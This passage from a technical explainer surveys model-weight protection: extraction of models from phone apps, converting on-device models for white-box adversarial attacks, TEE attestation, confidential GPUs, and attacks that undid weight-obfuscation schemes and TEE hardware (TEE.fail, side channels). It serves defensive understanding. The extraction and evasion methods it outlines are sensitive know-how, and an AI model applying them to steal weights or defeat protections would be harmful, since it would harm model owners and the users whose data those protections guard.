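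Sun and colleagues then ran apps with encrypted models and searched the phone's memory for decrypted copies. They recovered models from 66 per cent of the apps they analysed this way, including some whose developers had encrypted the files several times. Many apps used the same commercial models, so the leak of 18 different models affected 347 apps. They deliberately used simple tools, so these figures are a low estimate of what a skilled attacker could have taken. They contacted 12 major vendors and received five replies. Two vendors had been unaware of the leak or its impact, and two knew of the impact but had no good solution.

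A newer study, *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found an even lower rate of encryption. It examined 403 Google Play apps with models in TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), Google's format for phones, and found 1,345 unencrypted models and only 21 encrypted ones. The researchers extracted all the unencrypted models and 19 of the encrypted ones, whereas the method from the earlier study recovered seven. One of the encrypted models belonged to a skin cancer app with more than 100,000 downloads, and extracting it took about a minute. These figures suggest that encryption is still unusual, but they don't show that it has become rarer since 2020, because the study counted models instead of apps and covered only one format.

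An attacker can use an extracted model without understanding it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a tool called DeMistify, which extracts a model and automatically writes a script that runs it through the app's own code. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. Some developers compile the model into machine code, so that the app contains no recognisable model file. This takes more effort to reverse, but in their review of phone models, Huang and colleagues describe a program that reconstructs the calculation from the compiled code and produces a model an attacker can retrain.

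### Formats that cannot compute gradients

TFLite runs a model but provides no way to calculate its gradients. This hinders an attacker who wants to use the app itself to find adversarial examples. But the model file still contains the weights and the architecture, which together determine every gradient.

To compute those gradients, an attacker has to convert the model into a format that supports them. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, tried this on 244 TFLite models from Android apps. Standard tools converted only 16. Many of the others used features designed for phones, such as storing weights as whole numbers to save space, and the software that calculates gradients doesn't support whole-number weights. The researchers wrote a program that removes or translates these features, and it converted 92.6 per cent of the models. In most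 cases, the converted model's outputs were almost identical to the original's.

Earlier attackers had worked around the missing gradients by using substitute models. Attacks using the converted models succeeded 89.03 per cent of the time, up from 10.23 per cent for those earlier attacks, with changes to the input one hundredth the size. Leaving gradients out of a file format is an even weaker protection than the masking methods tested on servers, because the attacker holds the weights and can rebuild what the format left out.

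### How a TEE controls the key

With a TEE, the mole company would typically deliver its classifier to a hospital's server as follows:

1. The company sends the hospital the encrypted weight file and keeps the key on a server of its own.
2. The hospital's machine starts the company's program inside the TEE. The processor encrypts whatever the program writes to main memory, using a key that stays inside the chip. An administrator who reads the memory sees only encrypted data.
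3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the fingerprint, a random number chosen by the company's server, and a public key created by the program. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report. This signed proof of what code is running is called attestation.
5. The company's server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint is on its list of approved programs. If so, it encrypts the weight key with the program's public key and sends it.
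6. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and starts answering queries.

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is safe. If the approved version has a bug that writes the weights to a log file, the report will still be valid and the company will still send the decryption key. Attestation also depends on keeping the chip's signing key secret, because anyone who obtains it can sign a false report and ask for the weights.

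Phones also have TEEs, most commonly Arm's TrustZone, but fitting a language model into one is difficult. As *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues) describes, keeping the weights in protected memory takes up space that other apps could use, while reloading them for each request delays the answer.

### What confidential GPUs cost

Until recently, trusted execution environments (TEEs) existed mainly in CPUs, which are too slow for large models. Nvidia's H100 GPU shipped with confidential computing in 2023, and its newer Blackwell GPUs also offer it. The GPU joins a TEE on the CPU, produces its own attestation report, and exchanges encrypted data with the CPU.

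*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads on one machine with the protection on and off. With careful configuration, the protected system processed about 1 to 3 per cent less. With standard software settings, the loss was 30 to 40 per cent. The GPU's own calculations took no longer, and the extra time came from exchanges between the processor and the GPU and from encrypted traffic between GPUs. Larger batches spread the delay from processor–GPU exchanges over more queries. Asad and Grunseid both work for the company Confidential.ai, so an independent test of the lower figure would be useful.

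Loading models is slower because all the weights have to cross the encrypted connection. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested an H100 that repeatedly swapped one language model for another. The machine handled 45 to 70 per cent more work with the protection off. A provider that keeps one model loaded would avoid most of this slowdown.

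Even the worst of these slowdowns is tiny compared with that of encrypted inference, but protected hardware requires the provider to trust the chip maker and the machine's physical security.

### Whose secret a deployment protects

AI companies use this kind of hardware to protect either model weights or users' data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, announced in 2025, protect users' data. The user's phone checks the attestation report before it sends a request, so the company running the server should be unable to read the request. Neither system has to hide the weights from that company, which already has them.

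To protect the weights, the model's owner has to check the hardware's attestation report. Google announced in 2025 that customers could run its Gemini models in their own data centres on Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing. The hardware has to keep Google's weights from the customer and the customer's prompts from Google. Smaller developers can rent protected machines. According to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Microsoft, Google and Amazon were offering confidential computing for AI by 2024.

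### Splitting a model between a TEE and a GPU

Most phones and computers have no confidential GPU, and their TEEs are slow. Xiong et al. (2025), in *LoRO*, report that running language models entirely inside a device's TEE took 112 times as long as running them without protection. Researchers have therefore proposed splitting the model, so that the TEE does the small nonlinear steps and the ordinary GPU, which the device's owner can observe, does the large matrix products. With LoRO's version, inference took 1.49 times as long as it did without protection.

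The matrix products use the weights, so the TEE has to disguise them first. A simple disguise multiplies each formula's weights by a secret number and changes the order of the formulas. The mole classifier's weights for diameter and border could become:

| Formula | True weights | Secret multiplier | What the GPU receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer | (0.5, 0.4) | 3 | (1.5, 1.2) |
| Harmless | (−0.5, −0.3) | 2 | (−1.0, −0.6) |
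| Check again | (0.1, 0.1) | 4 | (0.4, 0.4) |

For the mole 8 millimetres wide with a border score of 4, the GPU calculates 1.5 × 8 + 1.2 × 4 = 16.8. The TEE divides by 3 to get 5.6 and adds the constant, −3, to get the correct logit of 2.6. (Real systems disguise the measurements as well.)

Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the weights much better, but designers can't use this method. As Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, the trusted execution environment (TEE) would have to multiply the input by all those random numbers to correct the result, which takes as much computation as multiplying it by the original weights. A useful disguise must take little computation to remove, so it has to follow a simple pattern, and attackers have repeatedly found ways to exploit these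 patterns.

### How researchers undid the disguises

Scaling and reordering leave the direction of each set of weights unchanged. We can draw the mole classifier's weights as arrows, with diameter along the horizontal axis. The arrow for "refer" then points at 39 degrees, the one for "check again" at 45 and the one for "harmless" at 211. Multiplying a set of weights by 3 makes its arrow longer without turning it.

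This matters because most developers fine-tune a public language model rather than train one from scratch, and fine-tuning changes the directions only slightly. Suppose the company started from a public classifier with arrows at 38, 48 and 209 degrees. An attacker can match each disguised arrow to the nearest public one to learn which formula it belongs to. The match is much clearer in a language model, where each arrow has hundreds of dimensions and unrelated arrows rarely point the same way.

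Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, tested this method against five disguises on models including BERT and GPT-2. After matching the arrows, they adjusted the lengths by training on a small number of the protected model's answers, and recovered the weights with over 98 per cent accuracy. The disguises barely reduced the quality of the resulting copies, which performed 1.67 times as well as copies made from answers alone, compared with 1.70 times when the model had no protection.

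The same researchers proposed a replacement called ArrowCloak. It also adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each weight vector, which changes its direction. The TEE can undo this with little computation because there is only one secret vector. The researchers argued that recovering the weights is as hard as solving learning with errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography.

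In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the argument that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as the learning with errors problem is to solve. A proof would have to show that any method of breaking ArrowCloak also solves learning with errors. ArrowCloak's designers only rewrote its equation in a form similar to that problem, which doesn't show this.

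Liu and colleagues then broke the scheme. All the added arrows lie along a single line, and a standard calculation can find that line by comparing hundreds of disguised arrows. The attacker removes the part of each disguised arrow that lies along it and matches the remainder to the public model. The attack used no queries, and the reconstructed classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39 to 99.54 per cent of test inputs.

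Using more secret arrows makes the attack less effective. On a BERT model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, agreement fell from 95.53 per cent with 64 secret arrows to 48.05 per cent with 512, which is no better than guessing. However, the TEE then has to remove the effects of all 512 arrows. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, a common size in BERT, this takes about 786,000 multiplications per token, while the original matrix product takes about 590,000, so the TEE would do less work by calculating the product itself.

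Zhou, Li and colleagues looked for a weakness shared by the whole family of schemes. They showed that several leading designs, including ArrowCloak and LoRO, disguise weights by combining the same four operations: reordering, scaling, changing a few individual weights, and adding vectors from a small secret set. Systems often change the disguise every few rounds to make it harder to study, but this helps the researchers' attack, because comparing several disguised versions of the same weights makes it easier to separate the weights from the disguise. The attack produced accurate copies of models protected by the existing schemes.

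Zhou and colleagues proposed two additional operations that reduced the copies' accuracy, on average, to what an attacker could achieve using only the model's answers. They tested these operations only against their original attack, without adapting it to the new defence, and do not claim universal security. ArrowCloak had also resisted the attack it was designed to stop, but other researchers broke it within about a year.

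A developer can defeat the matching attacks by training a model from scratch, since there is no public version to compare it with. This does not help against the attack in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, which targets systems that add random noise to the values they send to the GPU. To save time, the TEE in these systems prepares a small set of noise patterns in advance and mixes them in new proportions for each query. An attacker who sends the same input twice can subtract one disguised version from the other, which cancels the input and leaves only noise. After enough queries, the attacker knows every pattern the noise can contain and can filter it out. The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B in about six minutes.

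These results don't rule out a secure way of splitting a model. But Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* that existing schemes with security guarantees are slow because the TEE has to intervene so often, and that the efficient ones are insecure.

### Attacks on the hardware itself

All these schemes assume that nobody can see inside the TEE. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that challenges this assumption for servers. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs physical access to the machine and places a device between the processor and its memory to record the data passing between them. The equipment costs less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025).

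The recorded data is encrypted, but the encryption on these Intel and AMD processors is deterministic, so the same value written to the same memory location always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can't read a value directly but can tell when it recurs, and can use these repetitions to work out a program's secrets. The researchers extracted cryptographic keys this way from fully updated machines, including some that sign attestation reports.

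An attacker who steals an attestation key can sign a false report that an approved program is running in a TEE. The mole company's server would accept the report and send the key that decrypts the weights, and the attacker could then read the weights without any further attack on the chip. The researchers also used stolen keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, so that AI programs could run unprotected while appearing protected. The GPU's own encryption did not prevent this, because the system also relies on the main processor's report.

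SC Media reports that Intel and AMD do not intend to issue fixes. Both companies treat such physical attacks as outside the scope of what their products protect against. This position is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its buildings and watches its staff, but the developer still has to trust that company. It is much less reassuring for a model in a customer's own data centre, because the customer can open the machine at any time.

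Some attacks need no physical access. The Unmitigated Risk timeline lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that defeated an integrity protection in AMD's TEE through software alone, and a flaw Google disclosed in February 2025 that let an attacker load malicious low-level code onto AMD processors. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with an update, so the company's key server should also check that a machine has the latest updates before releasing a key.

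### Power, timing and memory traffic

A computer can also reveal a model through side channels, which are physical effects of the calculation. An attacker can measure these effects without breaking the encryption or reading the protected memory.

Power use, for example, can reveal a model's architecture. A large matrix product draws power for longer than a small one, so a recording of power use shows a sequence of peaks that corresponds to the model's layers. Huang and colleagues describe an attack in which a program was trained to recognise architectures from the power use of many public models on a phone, and was then used to identify the architecture of a hidden model.

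Recovering weights from power use or radio emissions is harder. In principle, an attacker who knows the inputs can guess a weight, predict how power use should vary across many inputs, and keep the guess that best fits the measurements. But a modern chip performs many multiplications at once, so their effects on these signals overlap. A 2024 review, *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels*, found practical limits to such attacks in tests on a commercial AI chip.

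Timing can reveal how a program uses memory. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast store called a cache, which several programs may share. An attacker's program can fill part of the cache with its own data, wait, and then measure how long it takes to read the data again. A slow read means another program has used that part in the meantime. Huang and colleagues cite an attack called DeepCache, which uses such measurements to infer the types and settings of a model's operations.

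Encrypted memory can leak weights through the repetitions that TEE.fail exploits. If a neuron always writes its output to the same place, an observer sees the same encrypted value whenever the neuron is inactive, because its output is then zero. The observer could vary the input and watch when that value appears to find the point at which the neuron switches. Cryptanalytic extraction has to find this point from the model's answers. In 2024, an attack called HyperTheft used repetitions in encrypted memory to extract weights from a TEE.

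A developer can reduce these leaks by making a program take the same time and use the same memory for every input, but this adds unnecessary work. It may be more practical to assume that the architecture will become known and focus on protecting the weights.

### The queries that the hardware allows

A TEE that works perfectly still answers the customer's queries, so it doesn't prevent the customer from using those answers to copy the model. At best, according to Wang, Dong and colleagues, a split model leaves the device's owner with no more than a customer of an online service would have.

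The device's owner may have more access to the model than a user of an online service. The owner can query it without paying for each query or being noticed for making an unusual number of them. The attack that copied part of LeNet-5 would take about eight months through an online service, but 24 days on a device that answered 1,000 queries a second. The owner may also be able to bypass the device's camera and send the model arbitrary numbers, which many extraction attacks require.

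The developer can put a query limit into the program running in the TEE, and attestation will show that the owner hasn't removed it. The program also needs a counter that the owner can't reset by restarting the machine. For an online service, the approved program can include a monitor that reads customers' prompts inside the TEE and reports only the accounts that seem to be copying the model. This gives the provider some of the oversight that it loses when customers encrypt their prompts with HE. However, the monitor can detect only the patterns its designers anticipated, and customers have to accept that a program is reading their prompts.
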